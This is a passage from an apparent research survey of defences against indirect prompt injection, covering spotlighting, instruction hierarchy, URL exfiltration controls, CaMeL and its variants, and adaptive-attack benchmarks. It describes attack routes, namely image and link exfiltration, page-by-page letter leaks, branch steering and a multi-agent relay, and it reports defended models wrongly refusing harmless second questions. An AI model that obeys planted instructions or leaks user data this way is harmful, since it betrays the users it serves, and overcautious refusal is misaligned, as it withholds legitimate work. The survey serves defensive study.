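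Withholding a page because of one chunk also makes false positives more likely on long pages. If each chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a page with ten chunks has nearly a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked. An attacker who can't get an assistant to recommend their product might also post an obvious injection on a competitor's product page, hoping the filter will hide that page.

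Microsoft is also developing a detector called TaskTracker that, like ARGUS, looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activity rather than in the text. Such methods might help with attacks whose text looks harmless.

### Marking outside text

If a page passes the filters, the application can still label it so that the model knows where it came from. Microsoft's method is called "spotlighting". It changes the way the outside text looks and tells the model, in the system's instructions, not to obey anything that looks like this. Microsoft describes three versions:

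- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the outside text. The marker is random, so an attacker can't write a matching one in advance and make the text seem to end early.
- **Datamarking** puts a special symbol throughout the text, for example between every two words, so that a line in a review becomes "The^battery^lasts^all^day". Even a sentence from the middle of a long page then carries a sign of its origin.
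- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another form, such as Base64, which writes it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model can decode it, but it looks nothing like an instruction from the user.

According to Microsoft, the versions differ in how easy they are to use, how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the model's work. Encoding makes the strongest distinction, but the model must also decode the page, so a weaker model may misread it. Microsoft researchers published the method in March 2024. Microsoft later added it to Prompt Shields and lists the method among the techniques it uses internally.

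The model still reads planted instructions in marked text, because it has to understand the text to summarise it. The marks could also fail as role tags did in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, if the model responds more to a passage's style than to its label. Those experiments didn't cover spotlighting, though, and a symbol between every two words is harder to overlook than a tag at the start.

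In video, captions and comments are the easiest content to mark because they are already text. An application could put delimiters around a soundtrack, but it can't put a symbol between spoken words.

### Reminders in the prompt

An application can also remind the model to stick to the user's task. Google's version, called "security thought reinforcement", surrounds the content with instructions telling Gemini to do what the user asked and ignore any hostile instructions. Microsoft writes its system prompts with the same aim and gives developers templates for writing their own.

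Reminders are inexpensive and don't require retraining. In April 2026, Gavish described how Google rewrites the instructions for defences of this kind and tests each version on newly discovered attacks. But a reminder is text in the same context as the attack, so the model may not give it priority. In its November account, Google accepts that system prompts alone cannot solve prompt injection.

A reminder can even backfire, as the warning did in Lu and colleagues' audio tests. A company can't assume that a reminder written for web pages will work for a soundtrack.

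### Training the model to rank instructions

The other approach is to change the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", which ranks instructions by where they come from. The system's instructions rank highest, followed by the application developer's, the user's, and finally any in material returned by tools, including web pages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, define the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that would satisfy the instructions of the source ranked i. Going down the ranking, the model narrows the set at each step:

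Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any answers in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page in English, and the page instructs AI systems to answer in German. No answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the page's instruction.

This rule has a gap if taken literally. The page could instead ask for a mention of the shop's newsletter. A summary in English can include that mention, so one response can satisfy both requests and the rule allows the model to comply. A provider could close the gap by adding a top-level instruction never to act on requests in retrieved material, or by training the model to treat such requests as having no authority.

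To teach the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues gave the model simple tasks with a high-ranking rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a particular format. A second model, with no safety guardrails, wrote lower-ranking messages designed to make the first model break the rule. It tested each message and used the result to revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The first model then answered the final message several times, and a short program checked whether each answer followed the rule. The team used reinforcement learning to reward the answers that did, so that the model would produce them more often.

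The tasks had to be easy so that a failure would show that the model had the wrong priorities, not that it couldn't do the work. The team used a program to mark the answers because a model in training can learn to fool an AI judge. The model could also learn a crude rule, such as refusing every request that mentions a password, so some tasks included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model failed if it refused them.

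Training GPT-5-Mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, in this way raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also reached the top score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents, although that test used a fixed set of attacks. On harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, its score rose from 79% to 100%. It did somewhat worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

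In many of the tests, the user's instructions conflict with those of the system or the developer. These tests are less informative about a search assistant, where the user is honest and the hostile instruction comes from a web page. The retrained model was also an experiment rather than a product.

### Training on attacks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also report using adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks by exposing it to them. OpenAI released an adversarially trained model for the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated attacker found a new class of injection. According to statements quoted by ITPro, OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning and focuses further training on the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak secrets from a conversation fail because this kind of safety training leads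 it to refuse.

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content that contains injections and rewards it for recognising and refusing them, even when they seem urgent or official. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial data in 2025. Gavish describes the same approach for later models, using new attacks and generated variations of them.

One advantage of training over a separate filter is that the model has the user's request as context. A sentence telling the reader to click a link may be normal on a page about resetting a password and suspicious in a hotel review. But the training uses attacks that someone has already found or generated, so the model may be weaker against new ones. Training also does little about false claims such as Germain's, because they contain no instruction to refuse.

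Two well-known research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to separate instructions from data. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes both. StruQ uses reserved markers to divide the input into an instruction field and a data field, then trains the model to give priority to the instruction field. SecAlign adds pairs of desirable and undesirable answers and trains the model to prefer the desirable ones. None of the five companies names either method as part of a product when describing its defences.

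### What the defences actually learn

In January 2026, Li and colleagues reported that defences like these often respond to superficial signs of an attack, and so reject harmless requests that show the same signs. They applied StruQ and SecAlign to two older open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and gave the models prompts containing two unrelated exam questions, neither of them hostile.

The trained models often refused the second question. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 refused 4% of second questions before StruQ training and 90% afterwards, although it still refused only 6% of first questions. SecAlign training raised Mistral's refusals of second questions from 2% to 90%.

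A model that has learned to ignore injected requests may also ignore legitimate ones, and some of these mistakes are hard to avoid. A simple injection is an extra request placed after the real one, but a user may also ask for a summary of a video and then, in the same message, for the price of the product in it. A defence has to distinguish requests by who wrote them, which their position in the prompt doesn't show.

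The researchers also tested five ready-made filters on harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". The table shows how often each filter wrongly rejected these prompts.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with trigger words | The same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
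| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a single trigger word raises wrongful refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points, both in these filters and in the trained models. Only two of the five filters showed a gap that large, and the trained models' refusals rose by about 12 points at most. The first two columns also use different prompts, so the trigger words alone don't explain the gap between them. In the last two columns, which make a fairer comparison, removing the words cut ProtectAIv2's rejections by 30 points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, so most of LakeraGuard's gap must have another cause.

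The paper's third claim, that defence training makes models worse on unfamiliar subjects, has weaker support. Most of the average scores it relies on match the scores from the two-question prompts, so much of the apparent loss of knowledge could come from models refusing to answer the second question.

The main finding is still useful for judging a provider's claims, because a high detection rate can come with many wrongful refusals. A low rate of wrongful refusals can also be misleading. PromptGuard2 rejected the fewest harmless prompts in this test, but it caught only about 22% of attacks in Zhang and colleagues' test.

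## How do providers limit the damage when an injection succeeds?

Some planted instructions will get past the filters and the training, and the model will obey them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Providers therefore also restrict what a hijacked model can do. These restrictions can work without recognising the attack, as long as they stop the model from sending out private data, spending money or deleting files on a stranger's instructions.

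Some of these safeguards are fixed rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as a ban on loading images from outside sites. Planted text can't override such a rule, however it is worded. Other safeguards use a second model to judge whether a proposed action fits the user's request. This model can handle situations that no rule covers, but it can also be wrong, and in some designs the attacker's text can reach it too.

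A central "Policy Engine" holds Google's fixed rules for Gemini in Gmail and Docs. According to Gavish, these rules cover user confirmation, web addresses and the order in which Gemini may use its tools. For example, a rule about order might stop Gemini from sending an email right after reading a stranger's document.

### How data leaves through a web address

Data usually leaks as it did in the Ask Studio and AI Studio attacks, where the model put private details into a web address on the attacker's site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so the attack works even if no page exists there.

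Users had to click the Ask Studio link, but the images in AI Studio loaded automatically. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (Willison) calls the image version "Markdown exfiltration", after the simple formatting code that many chat products use for their answers. Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone posts in order to show its title and a preview image. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) explains that a hijacked chatbot can therefore also leak data just by posting a link.

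The simplest countermeasure is to block images from external addresses, as Gemini does. Google also checks links in Gemini's answers with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces any that look unsafe with the message "suspicious link removed". The link check works best against sites Google already has reason to distrust, so an attacker with a new or respectable-looking site may get through.

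According to Stan Ventures, a search-marketing company, OpenAI's ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if a separate index has already found that exact address on the public web. The check doesn't depend on the site's reputation. The index has no access to users' conversations, so an address containing someone's private details shouldn't be in it. If an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT may ask the user or avoid the link. A related feature, Safe Url, detects when an address would pass on something the assistant learned in the conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

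Small leaks are still possible. An attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the index to list them, and have the agent open them in an order that spells out a password. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, which would make this harder but not impossible. It also warns that the check protects only those OpenAI products whose developers know about and use it. Fetching tools at other companies have had gaps too, including one that Ayush Paul found in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages, according to Willison. A public address may still lead to a page with false information or planted instructions.

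### Permissions, isolation and approval

A provider can also limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, who recommend restricting agents so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks. For instance, an assistant that only summarises videos doesn't need permission to send email.

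If an agent has to run programs, the provider can put it on an isolated machine that holds only the files for the task. An injected command to delete everything then wipes a temporary workspace instead of the user's computer. But isolation doesn't control what passes through any connections left open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated system with permission to send email, which an injected instruction can still use to send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

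Many products ask the user to approve actions that are hard to undo. Gemini, for example, lists the calendar events it is about to delete and waits for approval. Providers can also have the user type in passwords, so that the model never receives them and can't leak them.

### One electric bill

In November 2026, Google used an example task to explain how Gemini combines these measures. Someone gets a $389 electric bill and asks Gemini to find out what happened by checking the utility company's website and the old statements in their email.

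Gemini works in a microVM, a small virtual machine in Google's cloud with hardware isolation from other machines. When Gemini reaches the utility's sign-in page, it pauses and gives the user control of the live browser. The user signs in and then returns control to Gemini. On some devices in the US, Google's password manager can fill in a saved password on sites the user has approved, without showing it to the model.

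Gemini then reads the statements, other emails and some web pages about electricity rates. Google supposes that one of the emails is a fake promotion with a hidden instruction to collect details from the inbox and send them to an outside link. The classifiers might miss the instruction, and Gemini might obey it. But the outbound link rules restrict which addresses Gemini can open or pass information to, and the email can't change those rules. Google doesn't list the rules, so it is hard to judge how much an attacker could send through an allowed address.

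Next, Gemini writes scripts to extract the hourly usage from the statements and compare it with peak prices. A safeguard called Policy Guardian inspects every command, file edit and script before it runs. Routine ones pass a quick check against fixed rules. If one is unclear or risky, a second model compares it with the user's request and the session so far. Policy Guardian can then block it, ask the user, or send Gemini feedback to try a safer method. This also protects against ordinary mistakes, because an agent whose first attempt fails may then try something far too broad.

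The scripts show that the heat pump has been starting around 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive. Gemini can explain this, compare rate plans and draft a message to the company without further approval. If the user asks it to switch plans, it hands over the browser again so the user can sign in. Then the Action Safety Agent, which sits between Gemini's planner and outside websites, compares the original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the change. If the action has real-world consequences, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. It is meant to do this even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow".

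The link rules would apply even if planted text completely controlled the planner. Policy Guardian's second model and the Action Safety Agent offer less certainty because their judgements can be wrong. They examine commands and actions that come from the planner and may contain an attacker's words, and Google doesn't explain how it protects either system from those words. It also hasn't published figures on how often they miss a harmful action or interrupt a harmless one.

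### Chrome's agent and Lockdown Mode

Chrome's agent runs in the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to a bank or email account. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a safeguard called the User Alignment Critic. The planner, which proposes the agent's actions, reads web pages, so a page can hijack it. The critic is a separate model that checks each proposed action and vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and none of the page's unfiltered content, so a page can't give it instructions directly.

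The drawback is that the critic has less information to judge by. Suppose a user asks for a cheap, well-made T-shirt, and a planted review leads the planner to choose a particular seller. Adding a T-shirt to the cart matches the user's request, so the critic would probably approve it.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use. A separate function, also shielded from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent can read and another of sites where it can also click and type. Advertisements embedded from unrelated sites never reach the model, which blocks one route for injected instructions. Reviews and comments hosted by a shop still get through because they come from the same site as the product page. Chrome launched with a simpler version that had only the list of sites where the agent can both read and act. In August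 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limiting the agent to relevant sites but didn't mention separate lists.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes the blunter approach of turning risky features off. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February as an option for organisations with unusually sensitive data, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June.

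| | Chrome's agent | ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the web | Live pages on sites relevant to the task | Stored copies only, which may be missing or out of date |
| Addresses written by the model | Only known, public ones | No live requests from browsing |
| Acting on websites | Allowed if the critic approves | Agent mode is off |
| The user's part | Confirms visits to banking and medical sites, password sign-ins, purchases and messages | Turns the mode on, and can turn it off for a single chat |

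Lockdown Mode offers stronger protection against leaks because it doesn't rely on a model to judge each action. OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that data could still escape through connected apps or undiscovered methods. In workplaces, administrators decide which apps stay on. The mode leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, so it wouldn't remove an instruction that a "Summarize with AI" button had already saved there.

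### What the safeguards cost

Lockdown Mode has the most obvious drawbacks. Users lose Deep Research, shopping agents, file downloads and most images in answers, and someone comparing electric bicycles might get last month's prices. OpenAI says most people don't need the mode. That seems right for ordinary searches, since there is little to leak when the conversation contains no private data.

Confirmations take up the user's time and become less useful the more often they appear. The CaMeL paper, which presents a defence described below, calls this "user fatigue". Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that people who constantly have to approve things start saying yes to everything. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this kind of lapse. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while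 tired from jet lag.

Providers try to ask for confirmation only before important actions. Google doesn't want Gemini to interrupt routine research, and OpenAI says Safe Url rarely steps in. When it does, it shows the user the information that would leave the conversation, which should be easier to assess than a general request to open a link. But none of these companies reports how often users refuse a harmful action when asked, so the value of confirmation is largely unmeasured.

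The system's action must also match what the user approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proposes a design that ties each approval to one exact request, including the recipient. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient afterwards, the approval no longer works. In this design, policy rules approve most requests, and the user may have to confirm only the risky ones.

### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a more ambitious way to restrict a hijacked model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside content, while a quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools.

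Willison explains CaMeL with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. It works like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address under a name, and the privileged model never sees it.
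3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags, so Bob's address carries the same warning as the email.
4. Before each tool runs, a policy checks the tags. Fetching an email is always allowed, but sending one requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't trusted, CaMeL can ask the user.

The split between the models stops planted text from adding a step to the program. An instruction in an email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. But the split doesn't stop the email from giving a false address for Bob, which would send the reminder to the attacker. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this flaw in Willison's design and added the tags and policies to fix it.

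Chrome's critic borrows from this idea, as both Parker and Berschadski acknowledge. But while CaMeL's planning model never reads a web page, Chrome's does, and Chrome keeps the pages only from the model that checks the planner's actions.

### How well CaMeL works

Several groups have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, banking, Slack and travel accounts. The attacks are instructions planted in what the agent's tools return. Ma and Schmid compared CaMeL with an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used only the banking tasks and ran CaMeL on two newer models, with and without its policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided the AgentDojo tasks among teams of agents and averaged the results for five models. They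 ran CaMeL without policies and measured its cost on a separate set of 112 industrial tasks.

| Study | Comparison | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Schmid | No defence, then CaMeL | 31.5%, then 0% | 70%, then 30% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies, then with them | 0.4–1.0%, then 0% | 67–71%, then 37.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | No defence, then CaMeL without policies | 12.9%, then 0.2% | Down by 21.6 percentage points |

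CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all three studies, but it also stopped a lot of legitimate work. In Garby and colleagues' test, fixing the plan in advance was enough to defeat almost all the attacks. In about two-thirds of their attack scenarios, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call for. The policies blocked the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Some of the blocked tasks can't satisfy a strict policy. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the payment details have to come from the file, which CaMeL treats as untrusted.

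Peters-Gill and colleagues found that performance fell even without policies, though the drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are better at the difficult task of writing a complete program before seeing any of the data. They also had less to gain from the defence on this benchmark, because without it GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 followed only 1.5% of them. Most of the 12.9% average attack success rate came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers warn that a perfect score may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, which is a good reason to want a defence that doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

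According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences based on prompts or filters, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool call.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a value called "rich" to true, then change it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL never tags "rich" as depending on the balance. The program can then reveal that the balance is high by sending an email only if "rich" is true. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of mistake. It completed 65 to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and let through 2 of 1,296 attacks. Part of that better completion rate comes from letting the planner declare in advance that it will trust certain outside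 data, and both successful attacks exploited this.

### Later versions

Several later projects build on CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any of it runs. CaMeL would discover a forbidden payment only when it reached that step, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as

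AG(send money → not (recipient tainted or amount tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means the value depends on an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes it to the planner, which tries to write a better program. The map includes some paths that could never happen, so CaMeLoT may reject a few safe programs.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running under CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this text as untrusted. But the agent in charge pasted the summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its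 user's instructions and sent the email. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack in their benchmark succeeded after that.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the planner must write its plan before the screen's contents are known. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it could predict, such as a pop-up asking about cookies. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete as an ordinary agent, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five.

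Attackers can also exploit the branches. A web page can't add a step to the program, but it can influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". They put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its own instructions for dealing with pop-ups and clicked through to the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such attacks. Against the plain two-model design, 89.5% of them succeeded, only slightly fewer than the 94.4% that succeeded against an ordinary agent. The paper's defence, COBRA, fixes in advance which sites each branch may contact and which values it may send. It blocked every attack in the benchmark while keeping 97% of the two-model design's performance on ordinary tasks. Judging by Foerster and colleagues'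 results, however, the two-model design already performed a good deal worse than an ordinary agent.

### A permitted action and a false summary

CaMeL's guarantees cover actions, but search and video assistants mainly produce text. When a user asks for a summary of a hotel's web page, the program fetches the page, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows the user the result. If the page contains an instruction for AI systems to call the hotel the best in town, the quarantined model may follow it. The program ran as planned and the user was allowed to read the page, so no policy would block the summary.

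Garby and colleagues describe a case like this in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one of the two attacks that succeeded, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including the planted text. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack, although the agent had only repeated what was on the page. Other systems that track data have run into the same case, and Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of the whole approach, since the tags record where a sentence came from but not whether it is true.

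CaMeL also fits poorly with search assistants and Google's new video system, which may choose what to load next based on what they have just read. Its planner never sees that content, so it can only prepare for such choices by writing branches in advance, and a page or caption could then influence which branch the program takes.

The other safeguards have the same limit. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that in Lockdown Mode, an instruction hidden in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. In Google's example, one of the web pages about electricity rates could contain an instruction to recommend a particular plan. Nothing would trigger the link rules, Policy Guardian or the Action Safety Agent while Gemini was only reporting its findings. If the user then decided to switch, the Action Safety Agent would ask them to confirm, and they would probably say yes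 because they would already want that plan.

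## How do the defences score against attackers who adapt?

Defences that stop nearly every known attack often fail once attackers can revise their failed attempts. The strongest models of late 2026 resist these adaptive attacks much better than older ones, but companies have tested them mainly as agents rather than as search or video assistants.

The newest independent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan (2026), a company that looks for security flaws in AI models, launched it on 1 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that an attacker with 15 different attacks has a 2.3% chance of getting through against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models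 close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3%, and open models generally did worse than closed ones. Two products with identical filters but different models could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an attack.

Argon's result is relevant to search because Google offers the model in AI Mode, as the AI blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also runs private evaluations for AI labs, so it needs the conflict-of-interest policy it has published.

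### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

A fixed benchmark tests a model against one list of attacks, and developers can train on that list or on similar attacks. It doesn't test what happens when an attacker changes a failed text and tries again, as Chang and colleagues did to get past the perplexity filter.

No attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, but on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time.

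*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the best-known study of the problem. It examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, including spotlighting, StruQ, a later version of SecAlign and filters such as PromptGuard. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

The researchers attacked each defence with methods they could tune to it. An automated attacker proposed candidate texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. Human attackers also tried to break the defences. After this tuning, the attack success rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

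Those defences and models are now old, so the 90% figure doesn't describe current products. The lesson about testing still applies, also to much of the research on search and video. SearchInject, BrowseSafe, ARGUS and ERASE all got good results against attacks that nobody had revised to get around them, so their scores are best read as the most protection they might offer.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* (2025) describes automated attackers that Google DeepMind ran continuously against successive versions of Gemini. Here also, some defences, including spotlighting, did well against fixed attacks but much worse once the attackers adapted to them. The paper covers models that Google has long since replaced, but it helps explain why Google now trains Gemini on newly discovered attacks in addition to filtering what it reads.

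### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the fullest account of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers, including Anthropic. It has 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. In each one, an injected instruction is meant to make the agent cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment.

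The attacks came from a competition in which people tried to hijack leading models. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. The main score is the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
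| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than 15 against Opus 5.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. If they did, the gap between the models themselves is larger than the results show. Anthropic also warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results aren't comparable, because that model was one of the competition's targets. The selected attacks could therefore include some that had already succeeded against it.

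A more important limit is that the 15 attempts come from a fixed list, so nobody chooses the second attack based on how Opus 5 responded to the first. The list is harder than most because people wrote the attacks while watching how real models reacted, but the benchmark doesn't show what those people could do with a few days to study Opus 5.

The December tracker also allows 15 attacks, and Argon's 2.3% is close to Opus 5's 2.0%. This suggests that Google has caught up with Anthropic or come close to it, but the figures can't be compared exactly without knowing that both tests used the same scenarios and attacks.

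### Attackers that learn from failure

Anthropic runs a harder test with attackers that improve with practice. In coding and computer-use tasks, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. In the computer-use tasks, Claude looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard.

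To test browsing defences, Anthropic built 129 environments that it keeps out of Claude's training. They contain attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and each attack gets ten attempts. Anthropic chose environments in which Claude always sees the planted text, so a low score can't be due to Claude never opening the page. A program in each environment checks whether the attack worked.

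The table shows results for two successive Opus models with extended thinking, a setting where the model reasons at length before it acts. "Attempts" is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "scenarios" is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
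| Coding: attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding: scenarios | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface: attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Graphical interface: scenarios | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser: attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser: scenarios | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards vary by row. The first two tests used probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used auto mode, Anthropic's strongest setting, which adds a classifier that can block a dangerous action.

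Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three settings, even without added defences. But the per-attempt rates can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. In coding, only 0.56% of attempts against the unprotected Opus 5 succeeded, yet Shade succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. With Opus 4.8 in the graphical interface, the probes cut the share of successful attempts, so Shade needed more of them, but they did not reduce the number of scenarios it could eventually break.

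The coding results probably overstate Opus 5's resistance slightly. Anthropic trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, so it hadn't adapted to Opus 5 itself.

More capable models aren't always more resistant. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, but without safeguards it followed the planted instruction in 29.7% of browser attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, no attack worked against either model, so Mythos 5's protection depended heavily on the safeguards. Extended thinking also has inconsistent effects, making Opus 4.8 safer in coding but more vulnerable in the browser.

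In an older Anthropic browser test, an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the safeguards of the time and 1.4% with improved safeguards. That test used a different attacker, so its percentages can't be compared with the newer ones to show a trend.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic reports that the newer model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

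Cheaper models are also improving, though less evenly. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model designed for quick, repetitive work, largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of the tasks with a graphical interface. A company that writes summaries for millions of people has a strong reason to choose a fast, cheap model, so scores for a developer's flagship may not apply to the model that answers an ordinary search.

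### What repeated attempts reveal

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, and how it grows with repeated attempts gives some idea of where a model is weak. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes. In a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

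Suppose each attempt had the same chance p of success, regardless of the scenario or what had happened before. The chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

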